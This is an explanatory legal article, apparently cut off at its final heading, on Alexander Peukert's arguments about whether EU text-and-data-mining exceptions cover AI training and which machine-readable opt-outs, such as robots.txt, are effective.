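# Alexander Peukert on text-and-data-mining exceptions and machine-readable opt-outs for AI training

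## The two mining exceptions and Peukert's part in the debate

Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. EU copyright law has two exceptions that let people copy protected works for TDM without asking the rightsholder (the author, publisher or other owner of the rights). Both are in Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright in the Digital Single Market (the DSM Directive). Article 3 covers mining for scientific research. Article 4 is open to anyone, but rightsholders can opt out by expressly reserving their rights.

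The EU adopted the Directive more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. Lawyers now disagree about whether Article 4 covers training generative AI and what makes an opt-out effective. Alexander Peukert, a copyright scholar at Goethe University Frankfurt, has argued that training can qualify as mining and that only technical signals that web crawlers can read count as machine-readable opt-outs. He also co-chaired the drafting of the copyright chapter in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that model providers can use to show they comply with the EU's 2024 AI Act.

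### Why training needs a permission or an exception

Copyright does not protect facts or statistical regularities, and regularities are most of what a developer wants from a training text. The legal difficulty is the copying involved in collecting and preparing the material. In *Regulating IP Exclusion/Inclusion on a Global Scale*, Peukert (2024) describes how developers of general-purpose AI models (the AI Act's term for models that can perform many tasks, such as large language models) typically gather text, images and other material with web crawlers, in collections that can run to billions of items. Each download puts a copy on a server, and preparing the material for training usually produces more.

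Article 2 of Directive 2001/29, the InfoSoc Directive, gives authors the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit reproduction, including partial and temporary reproduction. In *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions*, Margoni and Kretschmer (2022) cite EU Court of Justice rulings that eleven consecutive words can be enough for protection and that a copy in a computer's cache memory counts as a reproduction. A separate EU right protects even unoriginal databases against extraction. The list of exceptions is closed, and courts must read it narrowly. EU law has no equivalent of the general "fair use" clause in American law, under which a court can excuse a new kind of use. A developer who copies protected works on EU territory therefore needs a licence or a listed exception. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), a body outside the EU, has described the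 legal position of training copies in the same way.

Margoni and Kretschmer think EU law is wrong to require an exception for extracting information from a work, since nobody owns that information. In their view, the Directive's broad definition of mining has made nearly all data-driven AI depend on a narrow exception. They expect developers who cannot afford licences to train on older, less accurate or biased data, or to import models trained abroad on material that nobody can check. Peukert accepts that training copies need a legal basis and looks for one in Article 4, without addressing their objection to that requirement.

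### Articles 3 and 4 side by side

Both exceptions use the definition of mining in Article 2(2). It covers "any automated analytical technique" for examining digital text and data to produce information, which "includes but is not limited to patterns, trends and correlations". The definition does not limit the technique, the scale or what the miner later does with the results, and the limits come from the two articles that contain the exceptions.

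| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Access | The miner must have lawful access | The content must be lawfully accessible |
| Opt-out | None; contract terms cannot override the exception | Yes, under Article 4(3) |
| Keeping copies | For scientific research, including checking results | As long as mining requires |
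| Security measures | Copies need secure storage; rightsholders may protect the integrity of their networks and databases | No equivalent rule |
| German provision | Section 60d, Copyright Act | Section 44b, Copyright Act |

Universities and research institutes count as research organisations if they work on a non-profit basis, reinvest all their profits in research or pursue a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. An organisation does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. A commercial AI developer therefore cannot ordinarily use Article 3 and has to rely on Article 4, which entered the Directive late in the negotiations after a proposal by the Dutch delegation.

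The exceptions allow developers to copy works to which they have lawful access, but do not grant that access. A subscription, an open-access licence or free availability on the web is enough to meet the condition. Margoni and Kretschmer regard it as hard to apply in practice. For a corpus of billions of items, the developer would have to know the status of each source.

The two articles differ on how long copies may be kept. A university may keep its copies so that others can verify its findings. Article 4(2) lets a miner keep copies only "for as long as is necessary" for mining. It sets no fixed period, and a company that wants to reuse one corpus for a series of models would have to argue that the mining is still going on.

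The opt-out has caused most of the trouble. Article 4 applies only if rightsholders have not expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means", the Directive's example for works that anyone can reach on the internet. Recital 18, part of the Directive's explanatory preamble, is stricter: it treats machine-readable means as the only appropriate form for content available online, though a contract or a unilateral declaration can suffice for other content. But it describes machine-readable means as "including metadata and terms and conditions of a website or a service". Metadata are labels for software, whereas terms and conditions are normally written for people, and the recital does not explain how such prose becomes machine-readable.

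Member states must turn a directive into national law, so a German court applies the German Copyright Act and interprets it in light of the Directive. Section 44b implements Article 4. It requires the miner to delete the copies once they are no longer needed for the mining, and under its third paragraph an opt-out for works available online takes effect only in machine-readable form. The German legislature thus wrote the recital's stricter rule into the statute. Section 60d implements Article 3 and extends it to individual researchers with no commercial purpose. Sierek (2026), in *AI Training for Scientific Research*, calls the two sections important but contested bases for training, and the Hamburg courts considered both in *Kneschke v. LAION*, a photographer's suit over a dataset of image links.

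### Peukert's roles and writings

Peukert has been professor of civil, commercial and information law at Goethe University Frankfurt since 2009. Earlier he practised as an attorney in Berlin and headed the US department of the Max Planck Institute for intellectual property in Munich, according to his university profile, *Prof. Dr. Alexander Peukert*. In 2023 and 2024 he chaired the European Copyright Society, a group of academics that comments on EU copyright law.

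The European Commission assigned the drafting of the Code of Practice to independent experts in three working groups, and Peukert led the one on copyright with Céline Castets-Renard of the University of Ottawa. More than 400 companies, rightsholders, researchers and other organisations took part in the opening consultation. Three drafts followed between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text came out on 10 July 2025. Goethe University Frankfurt's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt* recounts that Peukert kept a public diary of his private meetings with interested parties because of the risk of undue influence. The article also reports that every draft was coordinated with the Commission's hierarchy before it appeared, and that the Code needed approval from the Commission and the member states to have legal effect. The copyright chapter was therefore a negotiated text, and its rules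 do not necessarily reflect Peukert's own reading of the Directive.

His publications and lectures on AI training include:

- **25 March 2024:** *Copyright in the Artificial Intelligence Act – A Primer*, which appeared that June in the journal *GRUR International* (volume 73, pages 497–509). It covers the history, content and enforcement of the AI Act's copyright provisions and defends the application of Article 4 to AI training.
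- **13 June 2024:** *Copyright and the meta-regulation of intermediary services and artificial intelligence*, a short post adapted from a German journal editorial.
- **2024:** *Regulating IP Exclusion/Inclusion on a Global Scale*, a faculty research paper written for a volume in honour of the patent scholar Geertrui van Overwalle.
- **10 July 2025:** the copyright chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, with Castets-Renard as vice-chair.
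- **2026:** two articles that Peukert cites in his lectures as "2026a" and "2026b". In the first he denies that a trained model contains a reproduction of its training works. The second concerns the liability of AI providers for infringing outputs.
- **1 April 2026:** *Copyright vs. AI in the European Union*, a lecture in Tokyo.
- **23 April 2026:** *The relationship between the AI Act and EU copyright law*, a lecture in Kraków.

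The article "2026a" is probably one published in the German copyright journal *ZUM*. A slide deck from Multimedia Kontor Hamburg, MMKH (2026), summarises the *ZUM* article as sharp criticism of a Munich judgment on song lyrics. The sources for the two lectures are slides, which need some care as evidence because several points appear only as questions and the conclusions get about a line each.

Peukert has written very little on Article 3. The Primer's abstract mentions only the opt-out in Article 4(3). *Regulating IP Exclusion/Inclusion* lists permission for non-commercial uses as one option open to legislators, then moves directly to Article 4 as the EU's example of a middle way. Neither lecture deals with the research exception. The Tokyo slides cite the LAION case, in which that exception mattered, only as authority that assembling an image dataset is mining. This is understandable because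 his subject has been commercial model providers, but he has not developed a view on how far a non-profit dataset builder may rely on Article 3 when companies later train on the dataset.

Peukert's description of Article 4 has also changed slightly. In 2024 he wrote that it legalises copying for commercial mining. In the Tokyo slides he describes it as applying to "any TDM", which is closer to the text, since the article does not mention commerce.

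### Copyright and the AI Act as two kinds of law

Stieper and Denga recount in *The international reach of EU copyright through the AI Act* that the Act began purely as a product safety law and took in copyright later, in response to public debate. Its Article 53(1)(c) obliges providers of general-purpose AI models to "put in place a policy to comply with" EU law on copyright and related rights. In particular, they must "identify and comply with" opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the DSM Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Peukert argues that this creates no new property right. Copyright lets each rightsholder decide who may use a work and on what terms, whereas the AI Act, which Peukert calls "horizontal meta-regulation in the public interest", imposes general, preventive duties on providers.

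Suppose a crawler misses a photographer's opt-out and the developer copies one of the pictures in Germany. Under copyright law, that copy is an infringement if no other exception covers it, and the photographer can sue. Under Article 53, on Peukert's account, the question is whether the provider lacks generally effective procedures. One missed signal hardly shows that it does, and the principle of proportionality rules out zero tolerance. Public authorities, above all the Commission, enforce Article 53. The photographer can lodge a complaint, but Peukert reads recital 170 of the Act as suggesting that private parties have no further remedy. He expects collecting societies and other large associations to represent copyright interests in this system while the individual author becomes "invisible".

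A post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* (2025), treats the exclusion of private suits as an open question. It examines two possible routes in German law: section 823(2) of the Civil Code, which gives damages for breach of a statute that protects individuals, and section 3a of the Act Against Unfair Competition. Both depend on whether the AI Act leaves room for private enforcement. If a court allowed either claim, Peukert's contrast would be weaker on remedies but would still hold for the content of the duty, because the claimant would be complaining about a provider's deficient policy, not a copied work.

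The difference between the two kinds of law also raises a territorial problem. Copyright is territorial, so a copy made in Japan falls under Japanese law. Yet under recital 106 of the AI Act, any provider on the EU market should have a copyright policy, wherever the training took place. Peukert imagines a Japanese company that trains a model in Japan on websites hosted there and then sells it in Europe. On a "maximalist" reading, the company must honour opt-outs as if it had trained in the EU, while on a "minimalist" reading it has none to honour, because no one in Japan can make a reservation under an EU provision that does not apply there.

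In 2024 Peukert suggested an intermediate solution that depends on whether the scraped websites were hosted on servers in the EU. He defended it by arguing that Article 4(3) in practice gives rightsholders a right to control access, but he conceded that server location is a rather random test. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog post, the legal text doesn't support this solution, and the minimalist reading is contrary to recital 106. Two years later, in Kraków, Peukert contrasted "strict territoriality" in copyright with the recital and ended by asking whether the recital can bring copying in third countries under EU copyright law at all.

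Although Peukert separates copyright law from the AI Act, he argues that courts should interpret the two consistently. In the Kraków slides, he addresses the objection that the Act is irrelevant to the meaning of copyright provisions because copyright law is not AI law. He answers that the scopes of the two overlap, that the Act refers expressly to copyright, and that both pursue a fair balance between strong protection and innovative AI. He also cites Article 7 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires consistency between the Union's policies, and case law on the unity of the EU legal order. His conclusion can be challenged because, by his own account in 2024, the AI Act leaves the enforcement of conventional copyright law unaffected, and a duty on model providers to respect opt-outs does not obviously settle what the legislature meant by mining in 2019.

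## Whether Article 4 covers the training of generative AI

Peukert said in both of his April 2026 lectures that AI training "can qualify as permissible TDM". He chose "can" deliberately, because a developer who takes texts from pirate sites, ignores a valid opt-out or keeps the corpus longer than the mining requires falls outside Article 4, even if training counts as TDM.

Peukert's argument has four premises: the Directive defines mining broadly, Article 4 applies to any mining, the AI Act presupposes that Article 4 applies to model training, and courts must read EU law consistently. Critics mainly dispute the first and last premises. They also argue that Article 4 would fail a general test for copyright exceptions if it covered generative AI.

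### The definition of mining

Training adjusts a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training texts well. The resulting parameters are largely a record of statistical regularities in language. The definition of text and data mining in Article 2(2) includes generating information such as patterns and correlations, so training fits it on a literal reading.

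Peukert is more cautious on this point in the Tokyo slides than the conclusion suggests. He can cite the LAION judgment for the assembly of an image dataset, but for generative training he cites only a question then pending before the EU Court of Justice. The definition makes his reading possible, but his argument also relies heavily on the AI Act.

Haimo Schack, a German copyright scholar, argued in 2024 that Article 4 does not apply to commercial AI training. Tim Dornis, a law professor, and Sebastian Stober, a computer scientist, reached a similar conclusion in a study for rightsholders. According to heise online's *Study for rights holders*, they argue that developers extract not only the content of works but also syntactic information, meaning the choice and arrangement of words. Copyright protects that arrangement. In heise online's interview *Copyright and AI training*, Dornis adds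 that generative training yields no new insights, because a trained model can only generate more data similar to its training data. On this view, training has a different purpose from mining.

The point about insights is weak because the information Article 2(2) requires does not have to be new. Dornis's description is also hard to reconcile with what current models can do.

The argument from syntax is better, but it goes too far if it applies to all training. Anyone who mines a novel has to copy its wording first, and Article 4 exists to permit such copies. The objection should depend on what the analysis extracts from those copies. No author owns the way German speakers order their clauses, so a model that has learned this pattern holds information about language. If it can also reproduce a songwriter's verse, it has kept protected expression. The objection is therefore strong for memorised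 texts and much weaker for the rest of a corpus.

Another objection is that the 2019 legislature had analytical tools in mind and did not consider systems whose output might compete with the works they analysed. Peukert lists this among the contested questions on his Kraków slides. The natural reply is that the legislature chose open wording ("any" technique, "not limited to" patterns) so that the definition would not depend on the technology of the day. That reply is more convincing about the technique used than about its purpose, since courts have to read exceptions narrowly. A Polish draft bill of 2024, which Peukert mentions in *Regulating IP Exclusion/Inclusion*, would have excluded the creation of generative models from the national mining exception. The express exclusion suggests that the exception would otherwise have covered it, though the drafters may only have wanted to remove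 doubt.

The European Copyright Society (2025) put the scope of the mining exception first among the issues it wanted the EU to consider urgently. Peukert previously chaired the society, but its opinions represent a majority of its members, so his role doesn't mean he shares this view.

### What the AI Act adds

According to Recital 105 of the AI Act, developers may use mining techniques extensively for the "retrieval and analysis" of training content. The provider needs authorisation to mine a work if the rightsholder has opted out, which implies that it needs none otherwise. Article 53(1)(c) supports the same reading, because a duty to respect opt-outs from Article 4 would be pointless if Article 4 never applied to training.

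This is good evidence against Schack's position. Even Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament who drafted its 2025 report on copyright and generative AI, attacked the policy, calling the AI Act's reference to the Directive an inadequate solution. But it does not settle how much of the training process Article 4 covers. A court could accept recital 105 in full and still hold that the exception covers collecting and analysing texts but not any copies that end up inside the model. Article 53(1)(c) would still serve a purpose, since developers would have to respect opt-outs when collecting texts.

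Another objection is that a 2024 regulation cannot determine what a 2019 directive means, because the AI Act did not amend Article 4, recitals have no binding force of their own, and the later legislature may have misunderstood the earlier law. In response, Peukert relies on the EU's duty of consistency, citing the treaty and a Grand Chamber judgment of 18 December 2025, *Commission v Poland* (C-448/23), in which the Court of Justice told courts to ensure "the very unity of the EU legal order". That case arose from a conflict between Poland's constitutional court and the primacy of EU law. It supports consistency as a general principle but offers little guidance on reconciling a directive with a later regulation. In his slides, Peukert also refers to case law on reading different pieces of EU legislation together, which is more relevant, but he names no case.

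A court can use consistency with the AI Act to choose between readings that the Directive allows, but not to justify one that it excludes. The fourth premise therefore depends on the first. The AI Act is a good reason to read "any automated analytical technique" as including generative training, but only if the phrase can bear that meaning.

### The three-step test

Article 7(2) of the DSM Directive subjects both mining exceptions to the three-step test. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's legitimate interests. Someone who accepts that training is mining can still argue that it fails this test.

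The usual argument is "market dilution", an idea from the American case *Kadrey v. Meta*. Generative systems can flood a market with alternatives to the works they were trained on. According to the argument, this conflicts with normal exploitation even if no output copies anything.

Senftleben (2025), in *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?*, rejects that argument. The test concerns the exploitation of "the work", so a rightsholder must show harm to the market for a particular work. Copyright gives nobody control over competition from outputs that imitate a style, because ideas, concepts and styles are free for all to use. If an output does reproduce protected expression, the rightsholder can sue over that output without relying on the test.

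Senftleben also warns that if training conflicts with normal exploitation, legislators could no longer combine a right to train with a levy for authors, because an exception that does so is impermissible even if users pay for it. Developers would buy licences from owners of large portfolios or use open material. Other rightholders would still face competition from AI and would receive nothing.

This is only a partial defence of Article 4. Senftleben thinks that training without payment may unreasonably prejudice authors, and that fair remuneration, which Article 4 does not provide for, could reduce the harm to an acceptable level. A court following this reasoning could dismiss market dilution and still find that the exception fails the last step of the test. In Kraków, Peukert names the test as a contested question but does not answer it separately. His Tokyo slides list a statutory remuneration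 claim among proposals for reform, but he does not endorse it there.

### *Like Company v. Google*

The Court of Justice now has a chance to decide the matter in Like Company v Google (Case C-250/25), the first case on generative AI to reach it. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian web portals, alleged that Google had trained the language models behind its chatbot Gemini on the portals' press articles and had also reproduced the articles in answers to users. The Budapest court referred four questions, two of them about training.

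In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose role is to propose an independent solution to the judges, advised the Court of Justice of the European Union to reject both training questions as hypothetical, according to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). There was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. Training is also not an "online use" of a press publication, which is all that the special right of press publishers covers. He answered the questions anyway for completeness, saying that the mining exception, as a general rule, permits the use of protected works to train large language models.

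That is Peukert's main conclusion, and no one of comparable standing had endorsed it before. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also applies the three-step test. He treats training as a special case, finds neither a conflict with normal exploitation nor unreasonable prejudice, and concludes that the test "does not call for a different interpretation". He goes further than Senftleben, who had allowed that there could be a problem at the last step. However, Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that developers may not use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large collections of unauthorised copies).

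The question remains open. Szpunar cautions that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have only begun to deliberate. If they agree with him that the training questions are inadmissible, they will probably not answer them, leaving national courts with the opinion but no ruling. Some scholars might prefer that to a hasty judgment. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by foreign multinationals without securing creators' consent or a fair distribution of revenue.

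### Copies inside the model

Even if Article 4 covers every copy a developer makes while assembling a corpus, the finished model may contain further copies. The Munich I Regional Court ruled on whether it does in *GEMA v. OpenAI* on 11 November 2025. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued because OpenAI's chatbot answered simple requests with verbatim or almost verbatim song lyrics, including those of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and "Bochum".

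The court first examined memorisation, the ability of a trained model to output recognisable parts of its training data, as a question of fact. Verfassungsblog (2025) reports that it relied on three findings: the lyrics were indisputably in the training data, the outputs were clearly recognisable, and very simple prompts had been enough to obtain them. The court then held that memorisation is reproduction. Under the headnotes of the published judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the model fixes the work physically and people can perceive it indirectly. A text can therefore still be a copy when training has broken it up into parameters and the model contains no separate file of it.

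The court assessed the preparation of training data and memorisation separately under the mining exception, according to Förster's (2026) Hamburg slide deck, *GEMA vs. OpenAI*. It held that the exception covers copies a developer makes to prepare training data, because they allow only a "technical" enjoyment of the work and do not harm the author's interest in exploiting it. Memorised copies fall outside the exception because the model had absorbed the lyrics whole, including their protected wording, which did lasting harm to that interest.

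The court's view on preparing the data helps Peukert, but it has little weight as precedent because GEMA had sued only over copies in the model, so the court did not need to rule on preparation. Its finding about those copies is easy to overstate. Dornis, Ginsburg and Lucchi (2026), in *GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich I Regional Court, 2025)*, summarise the decision as a finding that AI training creates reproductions inside generative models, but the case concerned only lyrics that the chatbot could recite on request. If a model has memorised nothing, it contains no copy for the exception to cover.

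Peukert thinks that even a model that can recite a song is not a copy of it. He had assumed as much in 2024, and in his 2026 article in the journal *ZUM* he criticised the Munich judgment on three grounds, as Förster summarises them:

- A model is not a copy in the technical sense, because its parameters do not represent any particular work.
- The output is not fixed before the model generates it.
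- The court artificially divided a single event, in which a prompt leads to an output, into separate acts of copying.

*Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, supports the technical point. Collection creates ordinary copies on disks, and training creates mostly fleeting ones in memory. According to the post, this leaves a huge matrix of numbers that nobody can open to read a song.

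But unreadability is not decisive, because the InfoSoc Directive covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", and a compressed music file is also unreadable without software. Peukert argues more persuasively that such a file determines the song completely, whereas a model's output depends on the prompt and partly on chance. That difference is small when a simple request returns lyrics almost word for word, but it matters more when someone can extract a text only with elaborate prompting. Scholars and courts disagree about the result. Franz Hofmann finds the Munich judgment convincing at its core. A week before that judgment, the High Court in London, applying British law, held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the model was not an infringing copy.

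Peukert also uses the consistency argument here. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, including large databases and other sources. He infers that providers are allowed to market models trained on unlicensed content, which they could not lawfully do if every such model were an infringing copy. Förster also worries that the Munich approach might amount to a ban, because nobody can license all the data in a language model. Peukert's inference is a sound objection to a rule that all models are copies, but the Munich court did not adopt such a rule. The AI Act can allow unlicensed training in general without making every memorised song lawful.

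Even if the model is not a copy, rightsholders can still sue over infringing outputs. The Munich court held OpenAI directly liable for these, reasoning that it controlled what the model memorised and users merely triggered the output. Peukert would limit liability to providers that fail to take adequate preventive measures. For chatbots that retrieve press articles live, Szpunar proposes an intermediate rule under which the provider would be liable if the infringing use is inherent in its business model, or if it has no credible and effective measures against that use.

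The first-instance judgment in *GEMA v. OpenAI* is under appeal before the Munich Higher Regional Court. On 31 July 2026 the Regional Court ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno, whose AI generates music. The order, in LG München I's *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026), covers five songs and the chorus of a sixth. It prohibits Suno from storing them in the parameters of a music-generating model in Germany, which extends the court's approach from lyrics to music. It also prohibits Suno from copying them in the United States to train the model. Training copies were not at issue in the OpenAI case.

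### Training outside the EU

A German court's order against copying in America does not necessarily extend German copyright law there. Copyright remains territorial, and a German court can in some cases apply foreign law. Schack has proposed applying the law of the developer's home country instead.

Peukert follows the territorial principle. In 2024 he wrote that, if nothing else intervenes, a company can train its model on servers in a permissive country and release it worldwide once the courts there accept the training, because the model contains no copies of the training works. His conclusion about worldwide release depends on his view of memorisation. If the Munich court is right, a company that stores a model on a German server makes a new copy of any song the model has memorised, wherever the training took place.

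The AI Act may block this route even if Peukert is right about memorisation. Take again his Japanese provider, which trains at home and sells in the EU. Japanese law permits commercial copying for data analysis unless it unreasonably prejudices the copyright owner. (Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs has suggested that this limit applies if outputs compete with the training works or the developer circumvents a technical opt-out.) Assume the training was lawful in Japan. The three readings of Article 53(1)(c) then differ on whether the provider must also respect opt-outs under EU rules:

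| Reading | Training in Japan on Japanese websites | Training in Japan on websites with servers in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Maximalist | Must respect opt-outs | Must respect opt-outs |
| Minimalist | No duty | No duty |
| Intermediate ("lex scraping") | No duty | Must respect opt-outs |

Recital 106 supports the maximalist reading, since its purpose is to stop providers from gaining an advantage through lower copyright standards abroad. Peukert adds that EU competition law and the Digital Services Act already reach foreign companies whose conduct affects the European market. He also points out that the AI Act does not regulate a model while it is still in development, so it makes sense for the duty to take effect when the provider brings the model to the EU. A provider that had not complied could not sell the model there.

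The minimalist reading is based on the wording of the article, which covers only reservations expressed "pursuant to" Article 4(3). Another argument for this reading is that EU copyright law protects only against uses in the EU, so a policy for complying with that law need not cover uses elsewhere.

The intermediate reading, which Peukert calls "lex scraping", ties the duty to the act that Article 53(1)(c) addresses, a crawler's visit to a site that may have a machine-readable reservation. Peukert replies to the objection that server location is random by arguing that a publisher worried about AI training could keep its articles on access-controlled servers in the EU. A provider that ignored the controls would risk the Commission restricting its model.

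Peukert did not choose among the three in 2024. He called the answer "far from clear" and said one could consider lex scraping. In his summary, however, he leaned towards the maximalist side. He wrote that the AI Act "arguably" extends EU copyright standards to foreign training, and that a provider with global ambitions should follow the strictest rules of any market it wants to enter. He expected a "race to the top" as a result.

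In Kraków, Peukert left open whether recital 106 can bring copies in third countries under EU copyright law itself. That question has larger consequences than the choice among the three readings, which concern only a duty under the AI Act. If copyright law applied as well, a European author might sue the Japanese provider for infringement over copies that never left Japan.

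## What makes an opt-out machine-readable

If Article 4 covers training, rightsholders who object have to opt out in a form the law recognises. In his Kraków lecture, Peukert asked whether only "preventive technical protocols such as robots.txt" qualify, or whether reservations in ordinary language that a machine can understand also do. He concluded that "only technical protocols readable by crawlers" are machine-readable. On that view, a sentence in a website's terms of service does not opt its public pages out of mining, however clear the wording.

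### How Peukert reached his answer

Two years earlier, Peukert had treated the form of opt-outs as unsettled. In *Regulating IP Exclusion/Inclusion*, Peukert left three questions about Article 4(3) open:

- Can a rightsholder opt out after a developer has already copied the work?
- Can the opt-out cover a work as such, or only a particular digital copy of it?
- Which machine-readable form is "appropriate"?

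Peukert's footnotes show how much the possible answers differed. On whether an opt-out applies to a work or to a particular copy, he contrasted Margoni and Kretschmer, who stress that the law protects the container and not the content, with SACEM, a French music collecting society that had publicly announced an opt-out for its entire repertoire. On the form an opt-out should take, he quoted the copyright scholar Péter Mezei, who called the subject a "doctrinal and practical minefield".

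The same paper proposed that websites should be able to use machine-readable signals to allow AI training, refuse it or allow it on certain terms. Peukert argued that permissions for training have to be fully automated, so lawyers should treat a crawler's request and a website's reply in robots.txt or a similar file as legally binding declarations of intent to enter into a contract. Courts would interpret the exchange in light of customary online practice. The proposal doesn't by itself rule out ordinary language, since people usually make contracts in prose. It favours code only because it assumes that no human takes part in the exchange.

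Under Measure 1.3 of the Code of Practice, providers that sign commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt and any later version that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards organisation, shows to be workable. They also commit to following other machine-readable protocols, such as "asset-based or location-based metadata". Asset-based metadata applies to an individual file or work, and location-based metadata to a web address or site. These other protocols must either be approved by an international or European standardisation organisation, or be state of the art, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in talks at EU level.

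That second commitment was stronger than the drafters had first intended. According to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the working group's chair insisted throughout the drafting that the Code could require full compliance only with robots.txt, then the only international standard, and "best efforts" for everything else. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for users' rights, opposed this, as did rightsholders. Peukert met both AI companies and rightsholders, including OpenAI, Meta, Getty Images, the German press agency dpa and music publishers, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*.

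In Tokyo on 1 April 2026, Peukert summarised these commitments and argued for reading copyright law and the AI Act consistently, but drew no conclusion about machine-readability. He drew one three weeks later in Kraków, where his slide on how the AI Act treats the question cites only the first paragraph of Measure 1.3. The slides don't cover the other two questions from 2024. For signals on a website, however, his answer on form largely settles them in practice, because a crawler reads such a signal when it visits. The signal cannot affect a copy that the developer already has, or one on somebody else's site.

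### How the protocols work

A robots.txt file is plain text at the top level of a website. A well-behaved crawler fetches it first, looks for the lines that carry its own name and follows the rules listed there. These two lines tell OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from an entire site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for every path on the site. If two rules conflict, the one with the longer matching path applies, so a publisher can block crawlers from the whole site except one folder. Nothing in the file enforces these rules. In an interview by Kaufman (2025), in *AI Rights Reservation*, Haralambos Marmanis describes robots.txt as a suggestion that crawlers may or may not follow.

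The rules also address crawlers by name rather than by purpose, so a publisher that wants to appear in search results but not in training data has to know what each crawler does and keep adding rules for new ones. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a shared opt-out from AI training. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, explains that a site would write `__usage_ai-training` where the crawler's name normally goes, and the rule would apply to training by every participating company. Microsoft will honour it from 1 February 2027, and Google plans to do so early that year.

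OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls this a "voluntary effort". The proposal is one Anthropic engineer's draft and has no official status at the IETF, but Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks adoption by the largest companies could make it a de facto standard. Its status could matter under Measure 1.3 of the Code. A crawler that follows the existing rules looks for its own name and would skip the new line, so a signatory could argue that the Code doesn't yet require it to obey that line.

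The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) lets a site reserve rights by purpose. The flag `tdm-reservation: 1` reserves mining rights against everyone, and the site can add a policy file with licence terms. French publishers developed the protocol in a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), but it is not a formal W3C standard. *Copyright & AI* (2026), from the technology-industry blog Disruptive Competition Project, objects that TDMRep adds nothing to robots.txt and can contradict it, for instance when a site sets the flag but also admits OpenAI's crawler. The risk of contradiction is real, but TDMRep does add something, because a single flag replaces a list of crawlers that is never complete.

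Rights holders can also put an opt-out in a file's metadata. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, and the PLUS Coalition created a "Data Mining" field for photographs. The field stays with the picture when someone copies it, unless software removes it. According to the Disruptive Competition Project, web platforms routinely strip metadata when they compress files, anyone can alter it, and the field doesn't update when the copyright changes hands. Another problem is that a crawler usually has to download the picture, and so copy it, before it can read the field.

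Newer projects try to standardise both the vocabulary and the place where the signal appears. The IETF draft *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) lets a site write `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` in robots.txt or in the header that a server sends with each page. Keller and Thomson's companion draft, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), lets publishers allow or disallow each category of use, but in August 2026 its section on how such statements work still lacked consensus. Cooper reports that the working group has made progress on defining AI training but is still arguing about the use of web pages to answer queries.

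Really Simple Licensing (RSL), supported mainly by US publishers and content delivery networks, directs crawlers from robots.txt to a licence file that can include payment terms. It comes closest to Peukert's 2024 idea that signals should also be able to permit use on conditions. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* warns that, without open standards, this development could make opt-outs the basis for a new layer of intermediaries that charge for access to the open web.

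### One photo agency, four refusals

A photo agency might refuse AI training in its robots.txt file, its image metadata, its terms of service and a public notice covering its whole catalogue. On the widest reading of "machine-readable", the form of the refusal hardly matters. Marmanis puts this reading as "any rights reservation today is machine readable".

| Refusal | Peukert's reading | Wider reading |
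|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Counts for pictures on the agency's site | Counts for pictures on the agency's site |
| Image metadata | Can count if the protocol has international or EU recognition | Counts |
| Terms of service in plain English | Does not count | Counts if software can find and understand them |
| Public notice for the catalogue | Does not count | Readable, but hard to connect to individual pictures |

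The metadata entry is uncertain because Peukert's slide mentions asset-based metadata "as standardized internationally or on the EU level". The IPTC field is an established industry standard, but the Code doesn't make clear whether IPTC is the kind of standardisation organisation it refers to. CEPIC (2026), which represents picture agencies, wants the Commission to recognise the field alongside robots.txt and TDMRep, and points out that IPTC metadata have carried rights information with images for more than 20 years.

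Suppose the agency licenses a picture to a newspaper whose site allows every crawler. The agency's robots.txt file has no effect on that site, and the picture's metadata help only if the newspaper's software has kept them. If an opt-out attaches to the work, a developer can infringe by copying a picture that carried no warning, but if it attaches to the copy, the agency can lose its protection whenever it sells a licence. In practice, Peukert's reading exposes the agency to that loss unless the metadata survive.

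Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes, as a compromise, requiring machine-readable signals on the open web but accepting plain language for content behind access controls. The agency's terms would then protect the high-resolution files that customers see only after logging in. Peukert could probably accept this, because recital 18 lets rightholders use contracts and declarations to reserve their rights in content that is not publicly available online.

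### Terms of service and the wording of the law

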